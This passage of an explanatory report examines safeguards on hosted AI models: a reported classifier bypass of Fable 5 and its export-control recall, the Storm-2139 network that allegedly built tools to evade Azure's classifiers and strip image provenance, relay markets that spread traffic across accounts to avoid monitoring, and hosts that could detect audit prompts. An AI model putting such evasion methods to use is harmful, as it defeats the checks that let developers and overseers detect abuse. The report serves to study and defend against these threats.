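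Commerce gave no specific details of its concern in the letter. It may have worried less about what Amazon's researchers obtained than about what a better bypass could release, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic's comparison doesn't fully address that worry, because it shows only that this bypass revealed little, and a broader one might reveal more. However, Anthropic reported that no tester had found a bypass that worked across a wide range of harmful tasks.

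Anthropic has since started drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would score a bypass on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first criterion. The draft would help companies agree on what to fix first, but it sets no threshold for withdrawing a model from its hosts.

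### Whether the fix reached the clouds

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to stop many requests that were probably benign, so that a small failure would expose only low-risk tasks. It regarded the reported bypass as such a failure. After the model returned, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before.

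The new classifier probably reached the clouds with the returning model, although nobody has published a test to confirm it. The most direct statement comes from Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026), which told customers on July 1 that the model was the same and only its safety classifiers had changed. Its instructions refer to Anthropic refusing requests, so they may describe traffic that went to Anthropic's own service. Classmethod listed the new classifier among the changes on Bedrock, but it took the 99% figure from Anthropic and sent the model only harmless greetings.

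There are still good reasons to believe that the restored cloud versions included Anthropic's new classifier. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic built it, and if Amazon had restored the old version, the bypass that Amazon's researchers found would have worked again on its cloud. Microsoft's case is simpler because Anthropic operates Claude on Foundry and could install the classifier itself.

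The shutdown also made the update easier to coordinate. With Fable 5 off everywhere, Anthropic and each host could install the new classifier before letting customers back in. During an ordinary update the model keeps running, so if one host takes a week to install a new classifier, an attacker can use that host for the week, even if every other service has already installed it. Anthropic has promised to deploy preliminary measures immediately against the most severe bypasses, but it has not set a deadline for its hosts to do the same.

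### Whether remote access is an export

It is still unclear whether Commerce had the legal power to issue the order. When someone in Toronto sends a prompt to a computer in Virginia, the model's weights stay in Virginia and only text crosses the border. Commerce treated this as a "release" of controlled technology. It did so in an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce often sends these letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but one covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

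Commerce relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce's own regulations also let it require a licence when exports might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown saw some factual basis for using the second power, given what the models could reportedly do, but found no precedent for using it to require a licence for foreigners from every country.

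The main objection is that Commerce had long said the opposite about remote access. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, its export bureau held that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no source code or controlled technology. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. Mayer Brown also noted that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, separate from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

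The order is easier to defend if the controlled item is the model's output rather than the model itself. Working attack code sent to a user abroad does cross the border, and Mayer Brown suggested a narrower reading, that Commerce was concerned with such output. The need for a licence would then depend largely on how well the safeguards block dangerous answers. This reading fits how the dispute ended, with a better classifier, but it does not easily justify cutting off foreign users who only wanted help with ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets.

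Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate remote use of controlled items, mainly to stop foreign rivals from renting advanced chips that they cannot buy. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Supporters were still urging its passage on June 25, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) called the lack of such a power a dangerous loophole. Mayer Brown took the bill as evidence that Commerce did not yet have the power it used against Anthropic. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators also pass laws to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have.

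A lawsuit over the order ended without a ruling on whether Commerce had exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23 and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, and argued that the order went beyond the 2018 act. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

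In November, Commerce issued an interim final rule on one kind of remote access (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). Kurland (2026), in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, described it as restricting China's remote access to advanced computing power. In January, Commerce did not consider cloud computing services to be exports, so the rule is a clear change. But renting chips to run one's own software is different from sending questions to a model that someone else runs, so the rule seems to leave open the question raised by the Fable order. Developers and hosts cannot rule out another letter like the one Anthropic received.

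### Models that nobody can recall

None of this would have worked for an open-weight model. If researchers found a serious bypass of its safeguards, the developer could publish a safer version and ask hosts to adopt it, but people who had downloaded the old version could keep using it. Google planned to retire its hosted versions of several open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, on October 21, 2026. That would end Google's service but not affect anyone running a copy elsewhere.

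Downloadable models also matter to Anthropic's dispute with the government. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, belongs to a series whose earlier versions anyone can download. If a freely available model can do the same work, recalling Fable 5 does little to stop an attacker who is willing to switch models. A recall is most useful when the hosted model can do something no downloadable model can, which the government apparently feared was true of Mythos 5.

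Even then, the recall works only while the developer and its hosts hold the only copies. If someone stole Fable 5's weights from Anthropic or a cloud company, Anthropic could not recall the stolen copy, just as OpenAI could not recall gpt-oss from someone's laptop. Each additional host that holds the weights is another place they could be stolen from.

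## Unauthorised resale of access to OpenAI and Anthropic models

People can use a hosted model without permission, and without stealing its weights, by buying access from a relay. The relay sends their requests through accounts that belong to someone else or that a supplier opened under false details, so the host sees what looks like an ordinary customer. Microsoft went to court in 2024 over a network that resold OpenAI's models this way. In 2026, researchers, journalists and US security agencies described a much larger market that sells Claude to users in China, where Anthropic does not offer it.

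### Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images. An API key is a code that identifies a customer's software to a service, and anyone who has it can use the service at that customer's expense. These keys gave access to Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for hosting OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a network stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and generated thousands of harmful images. Many were sexual images of celebrities, made without their consent.

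Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators (who wrote the tools), providers (who adapted the tools and sold access at various prices) and users. Three of the seven users Microsoft sued did not appear to have made anything that broke its rules, and may only have wanted cheap or anonymous access. Some providers also had credentials for other companies' AI services, including what appeared to be stolen Google keys, so they could have kept selling access without Azure.

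Azure's classifiers checked prompts and images throughout, but Microsoft alleges that the network designed its tools partly to get around them. Azure also labels each image with its origin, but the network's system could allegedly replace that information with its own.

Azure's abuse monitoring was tied to the customer's account. Microsoft stored prompts and images for up to 30 days, separated by customer, and its staff could review what its software flagged. If they confirmed abuse, they emailed the customer. If the key had been stolen, that email went to the victim, who could cancel the key. Suspending the account would have cut off the victim as well as the thief. Microsoft also let some approved customers turn this monitoring off, so if a thief used one of their keys, Microsoft would have had no stored prompts to investigate.

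### What the lawsuit achieved

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia federal court on December 19, 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The case was initially sealed, and Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025) dates the unsealing to mid-January. By January 10, about five and a half months after Microsoft discovered the misuse, the judge had authorised the company to seize a website it considered instrumental to the scheme, according to news coverage listed in Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

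Contract law was of limited use to Microsoft. Its customer agreement forbids renting out the service and makes customers responsible for how others use it, but the customers in this case were the victims. Microsoft therefore relied mainly on statutes that apply whether or not the defendant has signed anything. Its main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against hacking, which required it to show unauthorised access and a loss of at least $5,000. It also brought claims under trademark law, racketeering law and the ban on circumventing copyright protection, and accused the defendants under Virginia law of interfering with its customer contracts.

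On February 27, 2025, Microsoft named four defendants in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the US and abroad.

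Microsoft presented the network's reaction as evidence that the lawsuit had worked. Members speculated in their online channels about who the unnamed defendants were, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed those lawyers to blame fellow members. One anonymous sender claimed a relay in the network had more than 3,500 users, but that sender wanted to incriminate other people. These reactions show that members were alarmed, but not that they stopped reselling access.

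Microsoft later wrote in *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a timeline of its cases, that it had "severed the group's revenue streams", but it gave no figures. For an earlier case against Storm-1152, a Vietnam-based seller of fraudulent Microsoft accounts, the timeline reports that fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60%. It also records arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two other cases. The Storm-2139 entry mentions no arrest or court judgment, and there seems to have been no public judgment since. Microsoft closed an important storefront and exposed several people, but it is unclear how much of the business survived.

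### The relay market for Claude

Storm-2139 was small compared with the Chinese resale market that Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described in May 2026. Chinese developers call the relays that resell access "transfer stations". Customers pay through ordinary Chinese payment apps, usually one yuan (about 14 US cents) for usage that Anthropic sells for a dollar. The cheapest relays charge 10% of the official price or less.

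Most buyers are people with ordinary uses for a good model, such as professors, students, hobbyists and professional programmers. Companies also send internal work through relays, and some software makers build relay access into their products. Others resell access to individuals on Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reported that six of roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sold access to Claude, according to someone who worked there.

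Relays are technically illegal in China too, because AI services must register and pass a security assessment. Qian found that most operate without doing so and are left alone while they stay small. She wrote that the Chinese government was not especially motivated to stop developers from using American models.

Anyone can check the prices Qian reported, but her explanation of how operators can afford to charge them relies on public discussions and informal conversations. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, summarised an investigation by Matt Lenhard that found a similar market but relied mainly on one Chinese forum thread. The two accounts support each other less than they seem to, because both depend on what people in the trade chose to disclose.

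The best independent measurements come from Team Cymru, a company that analyzes internet traffic. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning and later more than 80,000. Some of that increase is probably due to longer searching rather than growth. The relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company hosted more than about 11% of them, so no single company could shut down most of the market.

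It is hard to infer the number of users from the number of servers. In one cluster of 304 relays on rented American servers, Team Cymru saw connections from just over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong, or about 13 per relay. Many relays may therefore serve only a few people, although a whole office can share one address. Qian also mentioned developers who had built relays for themselves to keep their data private.

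Over the same eight days, those addresses sent the cluster about 14 terabytes of data. Team Cymru saw 17 relays upload only about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic's API. The rest could have gone to other relays, cloud companies, other developers or cheaper models. Team Cymru could not read the prompts or answers, so it could not tell which model produced the answers.

The 17 relays uploaded 58 times as much data as they downloaded, which the researchers considered consistent with automated, large-scale querying. Ordinary programming could also produce this pattern, because a coding assistant often sends many files and the whole conversation to get back a few lines of code.

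*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), from Okta, describes a relay that sold access to Claude and accidentally exposed records showing nearly 900 active users. That number is more reliable than an advertised one because the operator did not mean to publish it. Okta also recorded over 105,000 attempts in one month to sign up for free trials at an AI video company, from just 251 internet addresses. These were attempts rather than successful registrations, and the target was neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, but they show how few resources fraudsters need to automate sign-ups. Okta sells identity-checking software, so it has a commercial interest in making the problem look serious.

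### What the low price costs

When a relay uses a stolen account, the charges go to the account's owner. Kirk reported that one software architect received a $25,000 bill for AI usage he had not authorised, and that an organisation's unauthorised charges reached nearly $1 million before it stopped them. Willison worried that anyone who offers a public product built on a language model now has to protect it from an industry of resellers. He wanted AI developers to let customers set a strict spending limit, after which a key would stop working.

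The relay's customers may also pay more than the price list suggests. Developers usually charge much less for text that the same account has just sent, such as the earlier part of a long conversation. A relay that moves a conversation between accounts loses this discount, so the customer repeatedly pays the full rate for the same text. According to Qian, some operators may also inflate usage on purpose, but outsiders can't easily distinguish this from the lost discount. Some relays substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer ordered.

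Loss of privacy is probably the largest hidden risk to users. Every prompt and answer passes through the operator's server, where the operator can keep a copy. A programmer's records might include a company's source code, its technical plans and the corrections that led to a working program. Such records would be valuable for training another model, and several Chinese developers told Qian that relays made their real profit from selling them. She could not verify that operators were doing this systematically. She found collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear source on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but they may not have come from relays.

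If relay operators do sell their logs, their customers have less privacy than the Bedrock customers who objected to 30 days of storage. Amazon and Anthropic have published rules on who may read those records and when they must delete them, but relay customers cannot reliably find out who has a copy of their logs. Some Chinese developers have warned of fraud and blackmail based on leaked prompts.

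### The accounts that Anthropic counted

Anthropic had identified about 24,000 fraudulent accounts by February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using them for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The purpose was distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from doing it with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

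Anthropic could see the prompts, the payment methods and technical details of each request, so it had much better evidence than Team Cymru. It matched some of these details to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. But Anthropic published only its conclusions, not the underlying records, and it used the report to argue for US export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported.

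The companies reached Claude through commercial relays, and one relay network controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic said this network had mixed distillation requests with other customers' traffic to make them harder to detect. Qian thought Anthropic and the White House were wrong to treat relays as tools that a few Chinese labs had designed for extraction. In her view, any relay with many kinds of customers would carry mixed traffic. Her explanation better fits the wide range of buyers, and it is compatible with Anthropic's evidence about the three companies, because they could have been unusually large customers in an existing market.

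Just Security reported that three American developers, including OpenAI, disclosed large extraction campaigns that February. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reported that a White House memorandum of April 23 described the campaigns as deliberate and industrial in scale.

In September, a joint US advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies said Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens (fragments of words) from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by the middle of the year. They also said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Neither the 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 nor Anthropic's regional ban had prevented this.

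Anthropic argued that a model trained by distillation is unlikely to keep the original model's protections. The new developer can add its own refusal training, but training on the answers of Anthropic's models does not transfer Anthropic's classifiers, monitoring or account rules.

### Which safeguards work through a relay

When a relay really uses Claude, the model runs on machines belonging to Anthropic or an authorised host. The relay operator can change a prompt or choose another model, but it cannot retrain Claude or switch off its classifiers. Qian's claim that the operator, rather than the American developer, controls how the model runs for these users is therefore too strong in such cases.

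| Safeguard | Effect when a relay passes a request to the real model |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works on each request |
| Classifiers | Work on each request |
| Monitoring | Finds repeated patterns, but cannot reliably connect them to a person |
| Identity and regional checks | Apply to the account holder, not the user |
| Account bans | Close one account, while the user continues through another |
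| Contract terms | Bind the account holder, not the relay's customer |

Qian warned that a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon could hide behind a relay, as a programmer in Shanghai does. The relay would make that person harder to find, but it would not make Claude more likely to answer. Classifiers that block the request from an ordinary account should also block it from a relay's account.

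The classifiers are still somewhat less useful behind a relay. A customer who keeps triggering them on a normal account risks losing it, which limits how often most people can try to get past them. A relay's customer risks much less, because the account belongs to someone else and the operator has others. Storm-2139's users faced this lower risk, and some eventually got prohibited images.

Resale makes monitoring harder because one account may carry requests from many people, so an investigator who finds a dangerous prompt cannot tell which other prompts came from the same person. A relay may also spread one person's requests over many accounts. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged only about 700 exchanges each, a number a busy programmer might also reach. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts and noticing tens of thousands of similar prompts on the same narrow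 subjects. Someone who asked a dozen careful questions through different accounts would leave no such pattern.

Using several clouds makes this comparison harder. Anthropic found that relay networks spread their traffic over its own API and other companies' clouds, so closing one route did not stop them. Anthropic also cannot search Bedrock's records. The three US agencies recommended that developers, cloud companies and resellers compare what they see. Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical signs of abuse with other labs and cloud companies. Such sharing should help them recognize a known relay, but is less likely to reveal a campaign that looks harmless to each company separately.

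A relay can also mislead investigators, because if a criminal uses a stolen account to prepare an attack, the records point first to the account's owner. Some of the relay's customers may not know they are doing anything wrong. Kirk noted that many of these services have professional-looking websites, and a customer who has never dealt with Anthropic may not know that its terms forbid resale.

### Ownership rules, identity checks and account bans

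Anthropic has gradually tightened its rules on who may use Claude. Its requirement for a foreign phone number and payment card excluded many people in China but not the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. On September 5, 2025, it also barred any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or other unsupported regions, wherever that organization operates.

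This rule is most useful against large companies, which have public owners and something to lose, but some of them reportedly kept using Claude. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that several Chinese companies, including Ant Financial, had used Anthropic's coding tool without permission. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* also named ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and said the routes allegedly included overseas subsidiaries and Microsoft's Azure cloud. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources. If they were right about Azure, Anthropic's rule partly depended on what Microsoft knew about its customers, even though Anthropic operates Claude there.

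In April 2026, Anthropic started asking some Claude users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian called Claude the first major consumer AI service to check identity this thoroughly. Only certain kinds of use or signs of abuse trigger the check, which spares most honest users but leaves gaps. Qian wrote that she could still access Claude from mainland China without being asked for identification.

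An identity check shows that a real person opened an account, but not who types the prompts afterwards. Once a relay has some accounts that pass, it can sell access to any number of people who would fail. Qian also warned that the checks had increased demand for other people's identities. Someone in a poor country whose face and documents are traded this way could later get the blame for a fraudulent loan or bank account.

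Anthropic changed its rules again on November 12, 2026, so that both a user's location and a company's ownership determine whether they may use Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. Some users said Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified themselves with a Chinese passport, while others said they still had access. These individual reports were gathered a day after the policy took effect, so they are weak evidence of how consistently Anthropic will enforce it.

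Account bans are the quickest response and perhaps the easiest to get around. Anthropic conceded in February that when it bans one of a network's accounts, another takes its place. Qian estimated that suppliers could replace a whole relay within hours. Separate businesses supply the accounts, run the relays and sell to customers, so the loss of one operator does little damage to the others.

Prices are a rough test of whether the controls are working. If Anthropic had made accounts scarce, relays should have had to raise their prices, perhaps above the official rate. But Qian found prices of about a tenth of the official rate in the weeks after the identity checks began, and in September Kirk still found discounts of 70% to 90% in the wider illicit market. Low prices can also come from stolen accounts, substituted models or the sale of customers' data, so they do not prove that getting past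 Anthropic's checks is cheap, but they make it unlikely that the checks had created a serious shortage of accounts.

Reports from later in the year also suggest that the market survived. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) described rapid growth in October, though it was repeating another report. Anthropic's restrictions may still have discouraged many people who did not want to trust a relay with their work. Nobody has published an estimate of how many gave up, so it is hard to say how much the restrictions have reduced Chinese use.

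Customers can do more about stolen accounts than about fraudulent ones. Kirk recommended that companies limit spending on each key and accept requests only from their own network addresses, which would make a key useless to most thieves. He also favored passkeys, which tie a login to a person's device, and said that Okta had not yet seen them in any sign-up fraud it tracked. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that passkeys prevent fraud, because fraudsters have little reason to use them while so many services accept passwords.

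The US agencies also suggested making answers to suspected distillers less useful for training. Anthropic was already developing something similar and said it wanted to avoid making Claude worse for legitimate customers. This approach could hurt MiniMax or Moonshot without depending on a ban. But a relay mixes their requests with those of students and programmers, and if Anthropic confused them, some legitimate users would get worse answers without knowing why.

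## Third-party hosts that serve altered or substituted models

Model substitution means serving a different or altered model under the name of the one the customer asked for. Some relays do this by selling a cheap model as an expensive one. Companies that host models openly can do it too, because their customers see only the answers. The problem is most common with open-weight models, which any company can host. Li, He and colleagues found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) that 23 of 29 hosts on a Chinese platform offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models in late 2025.

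Large models are expensive to run, so hosts have a reason to alter them. A host can swap in a smaller model or quantize the original, storing its weights with fewer digits so that it needs less memory. It can also retrain the model, add hidden instructions, or change the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Any of these changes could weaken the model's refusals, even if the host only wanted to save money.

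### Comparing a host with a reference copy

An auditor can check a host by comparing its responses with those of a trusted reference copy of the model to the same prompts. For an open-weight model, the auditor can download the published weights and run them as the reference. Outsiders don't have the weights of Claude or OpenAI's main models, so they have to use the developer's own service instead.

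Even two unaltered copies of a model rarely give identical answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) made models always choose the most likely next word, which should have removed the randomness. Across 100 prompts, the output from commercial hosts still never exactly matched the output from the researchers' own copies, probably because of differences in chips and software. Auditors therefore test whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution, meaning that both copies produce each possible answer with the same probability.

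The simplest way to test a safeguard is to count refusals. Suppose the reference copy refuses 95% of a large set of harmful prompts and the host's copy refuses 88%. An auditor using only 50 prompts would expect about 47 refusals from the reference and 44 from the host, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

To decide how many prompts to send, the auditor chooses two error rates. The significance level is the chance of flagging an honest host, here 5%. Power is the chance of catching a real difference, here 80%. The number of prompts to send to each copy is then approximately:

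n = 7.85 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.88 × 0.12) ÷ (0.95 − 0.88)² ≈ 245

The factor 7.85 comes from the two error rates. The first bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the gap. With 245 prompts to each copy, chance typically moves the measured gap by about 2.5 percentage points. The auditor flags the host if the measured gap exceeds 4.9 points, which will happen about 80% of the time if the true gap is 7 points.

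Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small gaps need far more prompts.

| Host's refusal rate (reference: 95%) | Gap | Prompts needed to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 10 points | About 140 |
| 88% | 7 points | About 245 |
| 92% | 3 points | About 1,060 |
| 94% | 1 point | About 8,150 |

Even a one-point gap can matter, since a host that refuses 94% instead of 95% answers a fifth more of the harmful prompts.

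The two copies also need to run with the same settings, or an auditor might mistake a different temperature for missing refusal training. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that, across four small models, between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts got highly inconsistent responses when only the temperature or random seed changed. An auditor who tests 20 honest hosts at the 5% significance level should also expect about one false alarm.

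### What audits have found

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the wording of answers rather than counting refusals, which ignores most of what an answer contains. The test takes two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. It averages this count separately over pairs of reference answers, pairs of host answers, and mixed pairs with one of each. The statistic is the reference average plus the host average, minus twice the mixed average. If the two copies of the model are the same, it should be close to zero. To see how large it could get by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate it each time.

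With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of a model. It also detected retraining more than half the time when a model had been trained just once on 1,000 examples. It did so even when the retraining used code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so an auditor might detect a host's retraining with harmless prompts. The auditor would still need a separate test to learn whether the retraining had changed the model's refusals.

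In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints (each is one model at one host) at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity had the most failures. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang had co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. The researchers disclosed this tie and said that none of the companies had seen the work before publication. The results are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about these hosts today.

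Unauthorised services did worse in a more recent audit. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested three of the services in depth, with eight models at each. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the answers matched a different model from the one on sale. Two services sold a "GPT-5" whose answers looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open-weight model, and one of them charged OpenAI's full price.

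The matching method was fairly reliable on endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, where it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. It may still have been wrong to identify GLM-4-9B as the substitute for GPT-5. The third-party GPT-5 endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real model on a hard mathematics test, and a model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done much worse.

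A host can also run the right model badly. All three services passed the identity check for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their versions scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the services had reduced how much the model reasoned before answering, which saves money. Later work such as *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) tries to detect such reductions directly.

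The researchers sent harmful requests using published methods of getting around refusals and scored how harmful the answers were. Answers from the unauthorised services scored lower in some cases and higher in others. With one method, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on Google's service but about 0.67 on the unauthorised ones. With another, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 0.02 to 0.04 at one service, which is still very low. The lower Gemini scores don't necessarily mean better safeguards, because the scoring also considered whether an answer was valid, and a model that reasons less may give worse answers. Studying a model's safeguards through such a service could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about the official model.

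### Partial substitution and recognized tests

A host that substitutes only some of the time is harder to catch. When Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantized model into those of the original, Gao's test did no better than chance once the quantized share fell to 20%. The host in the invented example might reach its 88% refusal rate by sending one request in ten to a model that refuses only a quarter of harmful prompts. If it sent one request in twenty to that model instead, its refusal rate would be 91.5%, and the auditor would need to send each copy about 800 prompts rather than 245.

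Honest hosts also make substitution harder to detect, because they choose different settings and rarely document them. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adjusted two older tests, including Gao's, to tolerate this variation. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test could detect a host that substituted 10% of its answers.

The researchers' own test runs the genuine model to measure how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Changing the settings makes all the answers a little more or less surprising, so the test corrects for any overall shift and then counts the answers that still look out of place. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 US cents, it caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups. It wrongly flagged each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of trials.

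The test still had two weaknesses. In one setup, it almost never detected a substitute that was the previous version of the same model. It also flagged a host that openly added its own instructions to every prompt, in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with longer ones. Such instructions could make a model safer or less safe, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

This method requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to check a cloud company's copy of Claude. *KBF* (2026) describes an alternative that uses the developer's own service as the reference. It tests a model with questions at the edge of its knowledge, where different models tend to give different answers. In a test covering 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons without a substitution. But if a host had retrained the genuine model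 to refuse less, the model's factual knowledge would probably be unchanged and it would pass. Two other papers from 2026, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, describe ways to estimate what share of requests a service diverts.

All of these tests depend on the host treating the auditor like any other customer. Cai and colleagues pointed out that a dishonest host could recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Auditors can reduce this risk by keeping their prompts secret and making them look like ordinary traffic. For image generators, *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposed that the model's owner supply special test prompts, but a host that learned to recognize them could evade the test in the same way.

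Refusal tests are especially hard to disguise because they require harmful prompts. An account that sends 245 of them in an afternoon looks like an abuser's, and a host with good monitoring might suspend it before the test is finished. If the auditor asks for permission first, the host knows which account is running the test and could treat it differently from other accounts.

Cai and colleagues found stronger evidence in the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, but in March 2025 neither Bedrock nor Anthropic gave customers these probabilities. Cai's team considered proof of the model's identity from the host's hardware more robust, though it requires the host's cooperation.

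### Fraud and faulty engineering

A failed audit doesn't show that the host intended to cheat. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi models for others to host. After complaints about these hosts, it began comparing them with its own service. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results from November 15, 2025, based on 4,000 requests to each host. Moonshot checked whether the model asked to use a tool, such as a search engine, in the same cases as on its own service, and whether the model formatted its tool requests correctly.

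For the Kimi K2 Thinking model, format accuracy at 11 outside hosts ranged from 83% at Chutes to 100% at Fireworks, with Google's cloud at about 86%. Two hosts fell below Moonshot's 73% threshold for asking to use tools in the same cases as its own service, one of them by less than a percentage point. Moonshot's service scored only about 76% when it repeated the test, so the threshold was close to what a perfect copy would score. The difference was larger for an older Kimi model, which tried to use tools 644 times at the host Nebius and 1,274 times on Moonshot's service.

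Most of these failures look like engineering mistakes. Moonshot also tested vLLM and SGLang, two free programs for running models, which scored 76% and 73% for format accuracy with the older model. Four commercial hosts scored between 72% and 73%, so they may just have used similar software without fixing its problems. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer trying to match Moonshot's results described the program's initial performance as "broken". Another host, DeepInfra, had perfect format accuracy with the older model but only 87% with the newer one, which fits uneven engineering better than a policy of serving worse models.

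Moonshot later traced many of the complaints to wrong settings, according to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The company now gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find errors before customers do, and it has promised a public ranking of hosts. Its newer set of six checks covers settings, reading text in images, other visual questions, mathematics, tool use and programming. None covers refusals, so a host could pass all six and still answer many more harmful requests than Moonshot's own service does.

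Developers make mistakes on their own services too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that three faults made some of Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025, and that they affected Anthropic's direct customers more than its partner clouds' customers.

| Fault | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour | At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests | Less than 0.0004% of requests |
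| Stray characters appeared in answers, such as Thai in English text | Three models, for up to nine days | Not affected | Not affected |
| A software error disrupted the choice of words | Claude Haiku 3.5, and possibly two other models | Not affected | Not affected |

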